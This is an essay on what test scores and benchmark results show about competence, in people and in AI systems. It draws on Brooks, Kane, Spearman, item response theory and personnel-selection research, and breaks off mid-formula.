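# What a test score says about competence, in people and in machines

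## What do a test score, a performance and a competence each tell us?

A test score is a number that summarises how someone answered a particular set of questions on a particular day. People use scores mainly to draw conclusions about what they have not observed. A university wants to know how an applicant will cope with future courses, and a licensing board wants to know whether a law graduate can look after future clients. People now reason in the same way about artificial intelligence (AI). Developers publish their systems' results on tests, some of which were written for people, and readers draw conclusions about what the systems could do at work. People disagree about whether those conclusions are justified, and the disagreement is hard to understand without a few definitions.

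### Performance and competence

A performance is what an observer saw a person or a system do on a given task. Competence is the ability to do a whole range of related tasks, including ones that nobody has watched the performer attempt. This form of the contrast comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) wrote that computers play chess better than any human but have nothing near human competence at it. He counts more than winning as competence at chess, including the ability to explain why a certain type of move is good and to teach the game to somebody else. Brooks also thinks that observers go wrong when they judge machines by what a similar performance would mean in a person, but one can accept his distinction without accepting that claim.

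Linguists use the same two words differently. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky used "competence" for a speaker's knowledge of a language and "performance" for the actual use of it. He had in mind an idealised speaker, free of memory limits, distraction and error. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so it reflects that knowledge imperfectly. The linguist has to infer from it the rules that the speaker has mastered but usually cannot state.

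The two senses of competence differ in what counts as evidence. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows English as well as ever, so the slip does not count against her competence in Chomsky's sense. Competence in Brooks's sense is an ability to get things done, so a performer who keeps failing at the related tasks lacks it, whatever else the performer may know. Chomsky's linguist must allow for speech that falls short of what the speaker knows, while Brooks is concerned with performances that look better than the ability behind them. The question of what a score shows about wider ability concerns competence in Brooks's sense.

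### Tests, benchmarks and validity

A standardised test is one that examiners give and score in the same way for everyone, usually to compare people. If one candidate faced hard questions and another easy ones, or if their graders followed different rules, part of the gap between their scores would have nothing to do with the candidates. Michael Kane (2012), a former director of research at the National Conference of Bar Examiners in the United States, explains that when the questions have to change between sittings, statisticians adjust the scores for differences in difficulty, a procedure called equating.

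A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Many of the systems now tested are large language models (LLMs, or "models" for short), which developers train on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. A benchmark and a standardised test can have the same format and even the same questions, but AI systems take the benchmark and people take the test.

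The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies issue jointly, define validity as "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for a proposed use (quoted in Shepard, 2016, *Evaluating test validity*). On this definition, it makes little sense to call a test valid without saying what its scores are taken to show. The same score may be good evidence that a graduate knows basic contract law but poor evidence that she will win cases. Kane (2009) therefore advises keeping the interpretation modest, because every extra claim needs its own evidence. He also separates validity from reliability, which is the consistency of scores over repeated measurement. Scores can be consistent and still not support the conclusion drawn from them.

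### The everyday inference

Outside testing, people infer competence from performance without noticing. In a 2017 essay that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Brooks observed that we use cues from how a person does one task to estimate how well they would do a different one, and so guess at their "competence over a much bigger set of tasks".

A teacher's blog post, Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence*, shows the habit at work in marking. Suppose that a student hands in a sound paragraph on Karl Weick's theory of "sensemaking", which concerns how people in organisations interpret confusing events after the fact. The teacher would once have concluded that the student had read Weick and understood him. If the student also supplied an example from a workplace, the teacher would have credited the student with being able to do many other things, such as writing a plausible account of how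 the example was gathered. The reasoning has three steps:

1. This performer did A.
2. Those in the reference group who do A can usually do B.
3. So this performer can (probably) do B.

The reference group is the population whose pattern of abilities the observer relies on. Here it is students who write their own coursework. Observers seldom name this group, and the teacher had no reason to until the assumption that students wrote their own work proved false.

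Step 2 is a claim about a frequency, and one can write it as a conditional probability:

P(B given A, G) = (members of G who can do both A and B) ÷ (members of G who can do A)

where G is the reference group. It is tempting to read the result as a fact about the two tasks, as if writing the paragraph simply went with understanding the theory. An example with invented figures shows why that is a mistake. Let A be handing in a sound paragraph on sensemaking, and let B be explaining the theory aloud without notes. Of 100 students who wrote the paragraph themselves, 90 can explain it, so the probability is 0.9. Now take another 100 who had the paragraph from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which produced just such a paragraph for the teacher after a few minutes of coaxing. Say that 30 of these students can explain the theory. For them the probability is 0.3, and a teacher who cannot tell the two sorts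 of student apart faces 120 out of 200, or 0.6. The paragraph may be word for word the same in every case and the oral question certainly is. Only the group has changed, and the number has changed with it. The teacher's own remedy was to look from then on only at writing that students produce offline, which amounts to restoring the old reference group.

A is informative about B only as far as P(B given A, G) differs from P(B given G). P(B given A, G) can be high just because nearly everyone in the group can do B. If 88 per cent of a class can explain the theory, and 90 per cent of those who wrote a good paragraph can, then knowing that a student wrote a good paragraph raises the probability that they can explain the theory by only two percentage points.

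The other point is that moving from step 2 to step 3 requires a premise missing from the list: that this performer belongs to G, or at least resembles its members in whatever ties A to B. Every performer belongs to many groups. A law graduate may also be someone who crammed for ten weeks or who has failed the exam before, and the frequency may differ in each of those groups. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. It has no general solution, and in daily life people rely on a rough sense of which differences matter.

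### Kane's chain, from score to licence

The everyday inference goes from a test score to competence in one step. Kane divided that step into smaller inferences, each with an assumption that somebody can check. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to his framework, lists four. Scoring turns an observation into a score. Generalisation treats the score as a reflection of how the person performs in the test setting as a whole, including on similar questions that weren't asked. Extrapolation treats it as a reflection of performance in the real world, and the last inference applies it to a decision. An earlier version by Crooks, Kane and Cohen used the same idea but had eight links, from the administration of the test to its impact.

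Kane and his co-authors advised validators to put most effort into the most doubtful part of the argument, because "the overall argument is only as strong as its weakest link" (quoted in Lane, 1999). The argument can be even weaker than that. If four inferences each hold nine times in ten and fail independently, all four hold together only about two times in three.

A law graduate takes an American bar examination of the kind Kane described in 2009. She answers 200 multiple-choice questions in six areas of law, writes several essays, completes one or more simulated legal tasks, and passes.

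**Scoring** turns her answers into a number. The assumption is that the scoring rules capture what was good and bad in the answers, and that nothing irrelevant affects the score. If a multiple-choice question asks, for example, how a defence lawyer should react to a prosecutor's question to a witness, one option must really be the best. Legal judgement does not always yield a single correct answer, so the experts who write the questions make the options different enough for one to be clearly best, according to Kane in *The Role of Licensure Tests*. Essays are harder to score. The examiners prepare a model answer, train the graders on sample papers until they agree closely, and decide beforehand how much the quality of the writing should count. If a grader takes marks off for bad handwriting, the inference has already failed at this link.

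**Generalisation.** The board wants to know how the graduate would do on the thousands of similar questions it might have set, not just on these 200. Measurement theory models her observed score as X = T + E, where T is her "true" score, the average she would get over endless repetitions of the exam, and E is an error that varies from one sitting to the next. Generalising from her score assumes that the questions are a large and representative enough sample for X to be close to T.

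An exam's length matters because people perform unevenly from task to task. A student may research one legal issue very well and miss the point of a related one, a pattern Kane calls task specificity. He cites an attempt by the National Board of Medical Examiners to rate medical students at the bedside. Even after three years of work on the method, when two observers rated the same student in different situations, their agreement was no better than chance. A long exam averages out this unevenness. Reliability runs from 0 to 1, and Kane put it at about 0.9 for the multiple-choice part and about 0.7 for a typical written part. The usual formula for the standard error is the standard deviation of the scores times the square root of one minus the reliability. A typical error is therefore about a third of the standard deviation on the multiple-choice part and more than half of it on the written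 part. Combining the two parts brings the reliability into the low 0.90s.

**Extrapolation** is the step from exam performance to the claim that the graduate is ready for clients. Kane defines competence in a profession as the ability to use professional knowledge, skill and judgement on the kinds of problems that arise in practice. A two-day exam contains no such problems at full length, since a trial may last for months and the corresponding question takes a minute. Extrapolation therefore assumes that the exam tests skills that are essential in practice, and that its questions require those skills in roughly the way that practice does.

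Kane claims only that the skills are "necessary, but not sufficient". Knowing contract law does not make anyone a good negotiator, but a lawyer who is ignorant of it puts clients at risk. In the notation above, with A for passing and B for practising adequately, his argument supports a low value of P(B given not A, G). P(B given A, G), the probability used in the everyday inference, could still be middling. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 graduates in 100 fail and only one of them would have practised adequately, while 80 pass and 56 of them practise adequately. The exam has screened well, because the probability of adequate practice is only 0.05 for those who failed, but it is still only 0.7 for those who passed.

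Nobody can measure the figure for those who fail, because they do not get to practise. An employer is better placed because it can correlate hiring-test scores with later job performance (the correlation is the test's predictive validity), although it too sees little of the people it rejects. Licensing boards rely mainly on experts' judgement that the questions represent the field. They also rely on other requirements. The graduate has finished law school, where teachers could set projects lasting months, and has passed a character check. Kane treats the courses and the exam as complementary, each covering some of what the other cannot. The reference group for a bar score is therefore people who have met all these requirements, and confidence in someone who passes comes partly from the other requirements rather than the score.

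**Decision.** The board compares the graduate's score with the passing score and admits her. This assumes that the passing score is set in the right place. It should represent the basic level of competence expected for entry-level practice, according to The Bar Examiner's *Standard Setting 101*. Where that level lies is a policy question that expert panels can inform but not settle by measurement. The result also depends on how the parts of the exam are combined. Under the rule Kane recommends, a high score on one part can make up for a low score on another, which makes the result more dependable but allows a candidate to pass with weak essays. The decision is also final even though the measurement is imprecise. In Kane's example, a candidate one point above the passing score might well fail if he sat the exam again, but he has passed and is not allowed to retake it.

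## What did Rodney Brooks argue, and how was it applied to tests?

When a licensing board passes a law graduate, it relies on long experience of other law graduates. Nobody has such experience of a machine that answers the same questions, and Rodney Brooks argues that observers fill the gap by treating the machine as if it were a person. Brooks has worked in AI for 50 years, directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Since 2015 he has made the argument about one kind of system after another, but not about examinations. Bill Benzon, a blogger, applied it to examinations in December 2024. Brooks also tends to combine the argument with a separate claim that has held up less well, that the machines lack the competence people credit them with.

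### From chess programs to chatbots

Brooks's 2015 essay contrasting performance with competence has two main examples. The first is a chess program that searches a tree of possible moves. It chooses a move only because the move leads to a part of the tree where the opponent has fewer good options, so it can be a human player's sparring partner but not a teacher. The second is a system that gave a photograph the correct English label, a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who can do that can also see that the baby takes up the middle quarter of the picture. Brooks wrote that the system could only give each pixel a probability of belonging to a baby, and couldn't tell a robot where to hold a bottle. It might detect an eye-like patch and a foot-like patch, but it had no rule about where eyes and feet can be in relation to each other, so a grotesque collage of body parts could fool it.

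Two years later, in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, Brooks (2017) explained why such systems mislead people. If you ask a stranger in a foreign city for directions, and she replies confidently in your language with directions that make sense, you will probably go on to ask her how to pay on the bus. People also judge competence from failures. When an employee in a hardware store sends you to the garden tools for an electrical fitting, you ask somebody else about bathroom fixtures. People allow for differences between tasks too. They expect anyone who drives a manual car to manage an automatic, but may not expect a North American who drives an automatic to manage a manual. Brooks concedes that prejudice can distort these estimates of competence, but he thinks that people are generally good at them.

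He then turns to a photograph of people playing Frisbee in a park. Someone who describes it correctly can presumably also say what shape a Frisbee is, whether one can eat it and whether a three-month-old could play. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could answer none of these questions because they only produced labels. People who heard about the labels still assumed the systems had the competence a person would need to produce them. The shorter version of the essay, MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, concludes, "Human-style generalizations do not apply."

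LLMs made the argument harder to state, because they try to answer almost anything. In *What Will Transformers Transform?*, a March 2023 post written after OpenAI released GPT-4, Brooks argued that an AI program's competence could still be narrow "in a way that would never happen with a person". He reproduced an exchange in which the economist Gary Smith told ChatGPT that a table did not fit in a car because it was too small, and asked what was too small. ChatGPT picked the table, and then agreed that a smaller car might help. Brooks contrasted such mistakes with two replies that seemed funny and clever. He thought no person capable of the clever replies would be so bad with numbers and spatial relations.

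Brooks made this observation his first law in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*. When an AI system performs a task, observers immediately estimate its general competence in areas that seem related, usually with "wildly overinflated" results. Estimates are also inflated because, according to his second law, most successful deployments have a human somewhere in the loop. Owners pick up a Roomba when it gets stuck, and remote staff help driverless taxis out of trouble, so an onlooker may credit the machine with something that people did.

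A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed that the cars of Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, rely partly on human staff. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) quotes the company's explanation. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights that day, but a car sometimes sends staff a request to confirm that its choice is safe. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked junctions across the city. Passengers who had seen a Waymo cross junctions without trouble could not have known how much it depended on staff.

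In May 2025, Brooks argued that fluent language misleads people about LLMs. *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (Brooks, 2025) calls this "the classic con", in which a fast talker persuades people that there is more to him than there is. People who use language easily can usually also reason and know whether many propositions are true, but LLMs, according to Brooks, can only predict which words are likely to come next. He had made much the same complaint in a 2023 interview quoted by Futurism, saying that the models are good at "saying what an answer should sound like".

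### Benzon's step from tasks to tests

Brooks's examples are conversations, photographs, games and robots. When he discussed OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which included the model's results on the bar exam and other tests written for people, he quoted its warnings about reliability but did not discuss the results. Elsewhere he has discussed evaluation only in general terms, without addressing standardised tests. "We have to be careful [with] how we evaluate them", he said of LLMs in TechCrunch's *MIT robotics pioneer Rodney Brooks thinks people are vastly overestimating generative AI* (2024). In 2018 he predicted that the press and researchers would stop treating the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversing with it, as a valid measure of progress, and he has since recorded on his scorecard that they have.

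Benzon made the connection on his blog, New Savanna, after two years of hearing complaints about LLM benchmarks. He quoted Brooks on the stranger and the bus, then observed that many benchmarks are standardised tests designed to tell people apart. A test can do this while leaving out much of the work in a field, because the people who take it can also do other tasks that are hard to examine. Practising lawyers meet clients, take depositions (sworn testimony before a trial), negotiate and appear in court. The bar exam covers none of this, so Benzon thought it was a mistake to treat an LLM's result on it as a sign of overall competence as a lawyer.

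He added that a test presents a well-defined situation, while life is "messy and murky". Perhaps the hardest thing a person has to do is impose some structure on the mess, if only by asking a question, before dealing with it. For example, an exam question about a contract gives the relevant facts, but a lawyer may have to find them in a client's grievance and box of letters. Brooks drew a related contrast between chess and driving. He called chess a closed world with no surprises and roads an open one, where a driver may meet a blizzard or a sheet of styrofoam.

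Benzon overestimates what passing the bar exam shows about human candidates. Kane, who had inside knowledge of the exam, claimed only that the skills it tests are necessary for practice, and he relied on law school to cover much of what it leaves out. Correcting this strengthens Benzon's case, because if a pass doesn't establish a graduate's competence without three years of law school, it can hardly establish the competence of a model that never attended.

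### The argument, premise by premise

Neither writer sets the argument out formally. Combined, it comes to something like this:

1. People who can do A can usually do the related task B.
2. When observers see a machine do A, they rely on the pattern in people and conclude that the machine can do B.
3. In machines, A and B do not go together as they do in people.
4. So a machine's success at A does not justify the conclusion that it can do B.
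5. A standardised test samples part of the work in a field and relies on the pattern in people for the rest.
6. So a machine's score on such a test does not justify the conclusion that it can do the rest of the work.

The first four lines are Brooks's and the last two are Benzon's.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute as long as it includes the word "usually". Brooks supports it with everyday cases, not measurements. The medical students Kane described performed very unevenly from one patient to the next, so people clearly do not always fit the pattern either. Finding out how often they do would require statistics.

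For premise 2, Brooks relies mainly on memory. He lists more than twenty techniques and systems since the 1960s, from fuzzy logic to the Go program AlphaGo, that people took as signs of coming human-level intelligence. This is good evidence of repeated overexcitement, but only experiments can show how observers revise their estimates after seeing a machine succeed or fail. The first law also goes further than premise 2. Under it, observers overestimate the machine, which doesn't follow from the premise, because observers who apply the wrong pattern to a machine can just as well underestimate it. Somebody who saw ChatGPT recommend a smaller car might give up on it for every practical question, as a customer would give up on the employee in the hardware store.

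This objection also applies to Brooks's own argument. Part of his evidence that LLMs cannot reason is a collection of silly mistakes, which in a person would suggest a general incapacity. But if we cannot generalise about machines as we do about people, his warning against inferring too much from a clever joke also applies to a machine's mistakes, including those involving a table and a car.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which holds better for some machines than for others. It holds for the chess program, which outputs only moves and so cannot explain them, and in much the same way for the image labeller. An LLM does attempt task B and often succeeds, so for LLMs the premise has to be about how well success at A predicts success at B. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes the intelligence of these systems as inconsistent, "arguably" because of the limitations of networks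 trained to mimic human language. This inconsistency weakens the link between A and B without removing it. Researchers can measure how much of the link remains by comparing many models on many tests.

Line 4 also doesn't follow from these premises. Premise 3 shows that P(B given A, people) is the wrong number to use for a machine, but it doesn't establish what P(B given A, models) is. If someone tested a large number of models and found that nearly all of those that did A could also do B, then A would be good evidence of B in the next model, whatever the pattern in people. So line 4 should be read as ruling out only one justification for inferring B from A in a machine, which is that the two go together in people. Benzon's claim that a bar result is no indication of a model's competence as a lawyer is stronger. It implies that the result should not change one's estimate of that competence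 at all, and nothing in the argument supports this.

Premise 5 fits the bar exam well, and Kane would accept most of it. Benzon rightly applies it to "many" benchmarks, not all. Researchers wrote some benchmarks for AI systems from the start, and for these no one has followed human candidates into their later careers. Readers therefore have even less basis for interpreting a high score by what it would mean for a person.

 

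If line 4 is read in this narrower way, the argument holds, but only as a claim about evidence. The machine may still be able to do B, even if nobody was entitled to conclude that it could. In the invented class described earlier, 30 of the 100 students who got their paragraph from ChatGPT could still explain the theory. To show that a machine lacks an ability, one has to look for that ability and fail to find it.

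### What Brooks said machines could not do

Some of Brooks's negative claims were about the systems of the day, including the one about the labelled baby, "it doesn't know where the baby is". In 2015 Brooks wrote that researchers were already working on spatial structure and that nobody knew how long it would take. *Mask R-CNN* (He, Gkioxari and colleagues, 2017) described a network that outlines each object in a photograph and can also locate the joints of a human body. Brooks had not said that the problem with the baby was a lasting limit of the technology, and anyone who had taken it for one would have been wrong within two years.

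Brooks's claims about reasoning are broader. In 2023 he wrote that "GPT-n cannot reason, and it has no model of the world", where the "n" includes later models. In his post on the three laws, he wrote that LLMs "cannot reason at all". Evidence that later models can reason would therefore count against both claims.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the research organisation Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard, research-level mathematics problems. Models solved only a few of the problems when Epoch launched it in July 2025, but by September 2026 Epoch had declared it saturated, with the best model solving nearly all of them. Lucky guesses are an unlikely explanation, since Epoch designs the problems to resist guessing. If reasoning means working from a stated problem to a correct answer that is far from obvious, it is very hard to maintain that LLMs cannot reason at all.

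Brooks could reply that no test score can refute a claim about the process inside the machine. He objects to calling what LLMs do "reasoning but different" because, he says, they are not doing what people do when they reason. But he also says that using the word leads to gross failures in predicting how well the technology will work, and his own usage led to no better predictions. A reader who relied on "cannot reason at all" would have expected a lower FrontierMath result. His account of the process is also open to doubt. He bases it on the fact that LLMs predict the next word, which describes what they output and how developers train them, but not the calculations that produce the prediction. Brooks says that the learned weights of such networks are "not well understood".

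A test score can count against the claim that LLMs cannot reason at all, since one clear case of an LLM reasoning would refute it, but showing that a model has a mathematician's competence takes evidence about much else that mathematicians do. Pixton (2026), in *LLMs in math 2026*, gives a mathematician's view of the gap between some reasoning and that competence. He thinks 2026 was the year some interaction with LLMs became a net gain for his understanding of mathematics, but he still calls their effect on it relatively small.

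A much older column shows that a poorly supported forecast can still come true. In *AI: great expectations*, Brooks (1988) made fun of a Stanford professor who, by his account, had predicted in 1962 that programming would be obsolete within a year because people would talk to neural networks in English. When he reprinted the column in 2025, Brooks named the professor as Bernard Widrow, admitted that he had overstated Widrow's claim, and agreed that writing programs had become one of the more consistently successful uses of LLMs. He still thought the forecast was unwarranted in 1962, because Widrow was planning a machine with 1,500 adjustable weights, and doing what he predicted eventually took, by Brooks's estimate, more than a billion times as many.

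In his scorecard, Brooks concludes that the forecasts he made in 2018 were, overall, a little too optimistic. He had thought that a laboratory might demonstrate, in 2025 at the earliest, a robot carrying a parcel from a van to inside the front door, but by January 2026 he had seen no such demonstration. He points out that a nine-year-old can do this at a house she has never visited.

Brooks has conceded most on programming. He has said that when he first asked ChatGPT for help in moving a compiler to Apple's M1 chip, it recommended library calls that did not exist, though in 2023 he said its advice was accurate for the older Intel machines and wrong for the M1. In January 2026 he wrote that specialised coding assistants no longer caused such problems, and that "real progress" had been made in a "high impact, but narrow use field". He credits the improvement to "boxing in", or restricting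 what a model can say and do, and doubts that more training would necessarily have achieved it. His concession is compatible with the forecast Wladawsky-Berger quotes, that AI is not about to eliminate coding as a job, because a model can write a great deal of code without eliminating the job.

"Narrow" means something different here from what it meant in 2017, when it described systems that could label photographs and nothing else. People use programs in almost every other field. Pixton explains in ordinary language which example he wants computed, and a coding agent writes the program and handles his follow-up requests. Someone who has watched it do this will want to know whether it can do the next computation, perhaps in a different branch of mathematics. The fact that both tasks count as "coding" does not mean it can't.

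## Why does one good result predict others among people, and how well?

We can conclude that someone who does A can probably do B because people who do well at one thing tend to do well at others. Brooks took this pattern from everyday experience, but psychologists have been measuring it for more than a century. They usually express it as a correlation, written r, which is 0 if a person's standing on one measure doesn't help predict their standing on another, and 1 if the two match exactly. Scores on different mental tests almost always correlate positively. Test scores also correlate positively with performance at work, but a good deal less strongly, and specialists still disagree about how much less.

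### School marks, musical tones and the general factor

The English psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence* (1904), compared how the pupils of a preparatory school ranked in four school subjects, in music, and at telling apart two nearly identical tones. His main series had only 22 pupils. The correlations came out as follows:

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
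| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. As expected, pupils who were good at classics were usually good at French, but they also tended to be better than others at hearing small differences in pitch. These are only tendencies, and Spearman mentions that the best musician in the school was far from the top intellectually.

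The numbers also get smaller, with few exceptions, towards the bottom and the right of the table. Spearman explained this by supposing that every subject depends to some degree on one thing that they all share. Call a pupil's level of it g, and call the degree to which subject i depends on it the subject's loading, λᵢ. If we measure everything in standard deviations, then

score in subject i = λᵢ × g + a part specific to subject i

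and, as long as the specific parts are unrelated to each other, the correlation between subjects i and j is λᵢ × λⱼ. Loadings of 0.96 for classics, 0.88 for French, 0.80 for English, 0.75 for mathematics, 0.67 for pitch and 0.65 for music reproduce the whole table to within about 0.06. Six numbers then do the work of fifteen. A general factor is a dimension of this kind, a single statistical quantity that accounts for much of the correlation among scores on different tests.

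Spearman claimed more than his data could support. He concluded that intellectual work and sensory discrimination shared the same common element, with a true correlation of 1. For these pupils he reached that figure by averaging two estimates, 0.96 and 1.04, though no real correlation can exceed 1. He also had to explain away a larger project at Columbia University, where the average correlation between laboratory tests and students' grades was 0.06. Still, the basic finding has held up very well. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) describes positive correlations among cognitive tests as robust across tasks and populations. In modern sets of tests, the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people on a given test.

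Spearman thought he had found a rational basis for public examinations. Critics complained that high marks in Greek syntax did not show whether a man could command troops or administer provinces. He replied that one could measure how accurately each examination reflects general intelligence, and then how much general intelligence matters for the post compared with honesty, zeal and other qualities.

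### Why the scores go together

A general factor summarises correlations without explaining them. Van der Maas and colleagues therefore separate the statistical factor, which they regard as well established, from the much more controversial claim that it corresponds to a real quantity in the mind or brain.

Spearman believed in a single underlying quantity, which he called mental energy. Later psychologists have proposed mental speed, brain size, or working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. If one of these were the cause, a pupil would do well at both French and mathematics because she has a lot of it. According to van der Maas and colleagues, ample evidence shows that these factors matter for intelligence, but psychologists have not agreed that any one of them is the single cause.

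Godfrey Thomson, a critic of Spearman, argued that the correlations can be explained without any such quantity. In his model, the mind contains a large number of small, independent processes, or "bonds", and each test draws on some of them at random. If there are 100 equally important bonds and two tests each use 50, the tests will share about 25, half of what each uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. More generally, if the tests use proportions p₁ and p₂ of the bonds, the expected correlation is √p₁ × √p₂. In Spearman's model, too, each correlation is the product of two numbers, one for each test, so a table of correlations like his cannot show which of the two men was right.

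Other evidence might help to test Thomson's theory. Van der Maas and colleagues list three objections that Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised against it. First, some very narrow tests, which ought to use few bonds, have high loadings on the general factor. Second, repeating a string of digits forwards and backwards ought to use many of the same bonds, yet scores on the two tasks correlate only modestly. Third, brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, where the theory predicts a general decline. Kovacs and Conway (2019) defend a newer theory of overlap, in which the shared processes are mainly the executive ones that direct attention and keep a goal in mind. This theory answers the first objection fairly well, because a narrow test can still demand a lot of attention. They also note that the broad ability that best predicts the others is fluid reasoning, the ability to solve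 new problems without relying on acquired skills or knowledge.

Van der Maas and colleagues have a different explanation, which they call mutualism. Abilities start out unrelated and help each other to grow. Better short-term memory, for example, helps a child to develop better strategies for thinking, and better strategies make the memory more efficient. The model borrows an equation that biologists use for interacting species:

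dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, aᵢ is the speed at which it grows, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach by itself, and Mᵢⱼ is the amount of help it gets from ability j. The sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, that is, when the ability has reached its own limit plus what the others contribute.

Two abilities can become correlated without a general ability behind them if each helps the other. Suppose their limits, K₁ and K₂, are unrelated and vary equally from person to person, and each ability helps the other with a weight of 0.2. Solving the two equations gives final levels proportional to K₁ + 0.2K₂ and K₂ + 0.2K₁. Each level depends partly on the other ability's limit, so the two levels correlate at about 0.38 across people.

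Someone who only wants to predict one ability from another within the same population doesn't need to know which explanation is right. But the explanation matters when the performer acquired the first ability in an unusual way. If French and mathematics are correlated because they developed together during childhood, the correlation is no reason to expect mathematical ability from a performer that learned French another way. Similarly, a general factor found in a new group, such as a collection of AI models, may have a different cause than it does in schoolchildren.

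### Which questions get into a test

Test makers write more questions than they need, try them out on a sample of candidates and keep the ones that separate stronger candidates from weaker ones. To decide which those are, they mostly use item response theory, a family of models that relate a candidate's ability to the chance of answering a particular question correctly. A common version has two parameters for each question:

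P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The candidate's ability is θ, usually scaled so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The question's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a candidate has an even chance of getting it right. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply that chance rises as ability increases around that point.

If a question is of average difficulty (b = 0) and a is 2, a candidate one standard deviation above average ability answers correctly 88 per cent of the time, and a candidate one standard deviation below it 12 per cent of the time. If a is 0.3, the figures are 57 and 43 per cent, so a right answer is very weak evidence of ability. Jeremy Roschelle, a learning scientist, explains in Communications of the ACM that test makers throw out questions that do not discriminate between stronger and weaker candidates.

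Examiners with only two days for testing should also leave out very easy questions, even those with respectable discrimination. Suppose a question has discrimination a = 1 and difficulty b = −5. A candidate two standard deviations below the average will get it right 95 per cent of the time, and an average candidate more than 99 per cent of the time. In this model, the information a question gives about ability is a²P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct answer. For an average candidate, this question gives about one thirty-eighth as much information as one with the same discrimination and a difficulty of 0.

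Exams therefore don't test abilities that every candidate has. No bar exam checks whether a candidate can work out which of two dated letters came first, or remember at four o'clock which client she was talking to at three, though a lawyer couldn't do the job without both abilities. Examiners are right to be confident that someone who passes has them, but they could be just as confident about someone who fails, because their confidence comes from knowing what sort of person sits the exam. Roschelle concludes that because test makers calibrate questions on people, the calibration isn't guaranteed to hold for AI.

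### From test scores to work

Spearman's question about general intelligence and particular jobs became a research field. Industrial psychologists usually estimate a test's predictive validity from supervisors' ratings. For decades the most influential figure was the 0.51 that Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998 for tests of general cognitive ability. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reexamined how Schmidt and Hunter had reached it.

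The correlation of 0.51 for jobs of medium complexity came from studies by the United States Employment Service, which mostly tested people already in a job. The average correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings was 0.28 before two corrections. The first allowed for the unreliability of the ratings, since two supervisors often disagree about the same worker. Hunter took the ratings' reliability to be 0.60, and dividing 0.28 by the square root of 0.60 gives 0.36. The second correction, for restriction of range, raised this by 42 per cent to 0.51.

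Restriction of range occurs when researchers can observe only part of the population they want to draw conclusions about. Suppose that a test would correlate at 0.5 with job performance among all applicants, and that an employer hires the top half by score. The employer never observes the job performance of the low scorers, who would mostly have done worse. Among the people hired, the standard deviation of the scores is only 0.6 of what it was among the applicants, and the correlation is about 0.33. An employer who studied only its own staff would therefore underestimate the test. The correction reverses this calculation, but applying it requires knowing how much the range shrank.

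Sackett and colleagues argue that the range of test scores can hardly have narrowed in the Employment Service studies, because employers had not used the test to choose their staff. They had chosen them in some other way, perhaps by interview, which narrows the range only to the extent that it favours high scorers. The highest correlations Sackett and colleagues could find between different selection methods were around 0.5. At that level, unless an employer hires fewer than one applicant in ten, the standard deviation of the test scores stays at 90 per cent or more of its original value and the correction is generally under 10 per cent. A correction as large as Hunter's would require a correlation of 0.8 or higher. They therefore removed Hunter's correction, pooled the American results with European ones and arrived at 0.31. They admit that they had used the old method themselves and taught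 it to their students.

Studies from this century give even lower figures. In *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), Sackett, Demeke and colleagues pooled 153 samples with 40,740 people. The average observed correlation was 0.16, or 0.22 after correction.

Several specialists reject the revision. Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, object that the case against the old corrections was mainly conceptual, and that a challenge this important needs empirical evidence. According to Sackett and colleagues in *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems*, Ones and Viswesvaran point out that cognitive tests show similar observed correlations in applicants and existing staff, and infer that the range is similarly restricted in both. Oh, Le and Roth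 (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, dispute the advice against correcting studies of existing staff. *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* replies that correction is right when researchers have the information it requires, but that studies often do not report how the staff were originally chosen. The argument continued in September 2025, when Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues published *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

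Sackett and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument about the data behind the 0.51. A correction that assumes heavy selection on test scores is hard to justify where employers never used the scores. But even a small restriction in the range of scores tends to lower the correlation, so an uncorrected figure is probably a little too low.

How much would it help to know which side is right? Suppose that test scores and job performance among applicants follow a bivariate normal distribution, which means roughly that both have a bell-shaped distribution and that one rises in a straight line with the other, with some scatter. Then

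P(top half at work, given top half on the test) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

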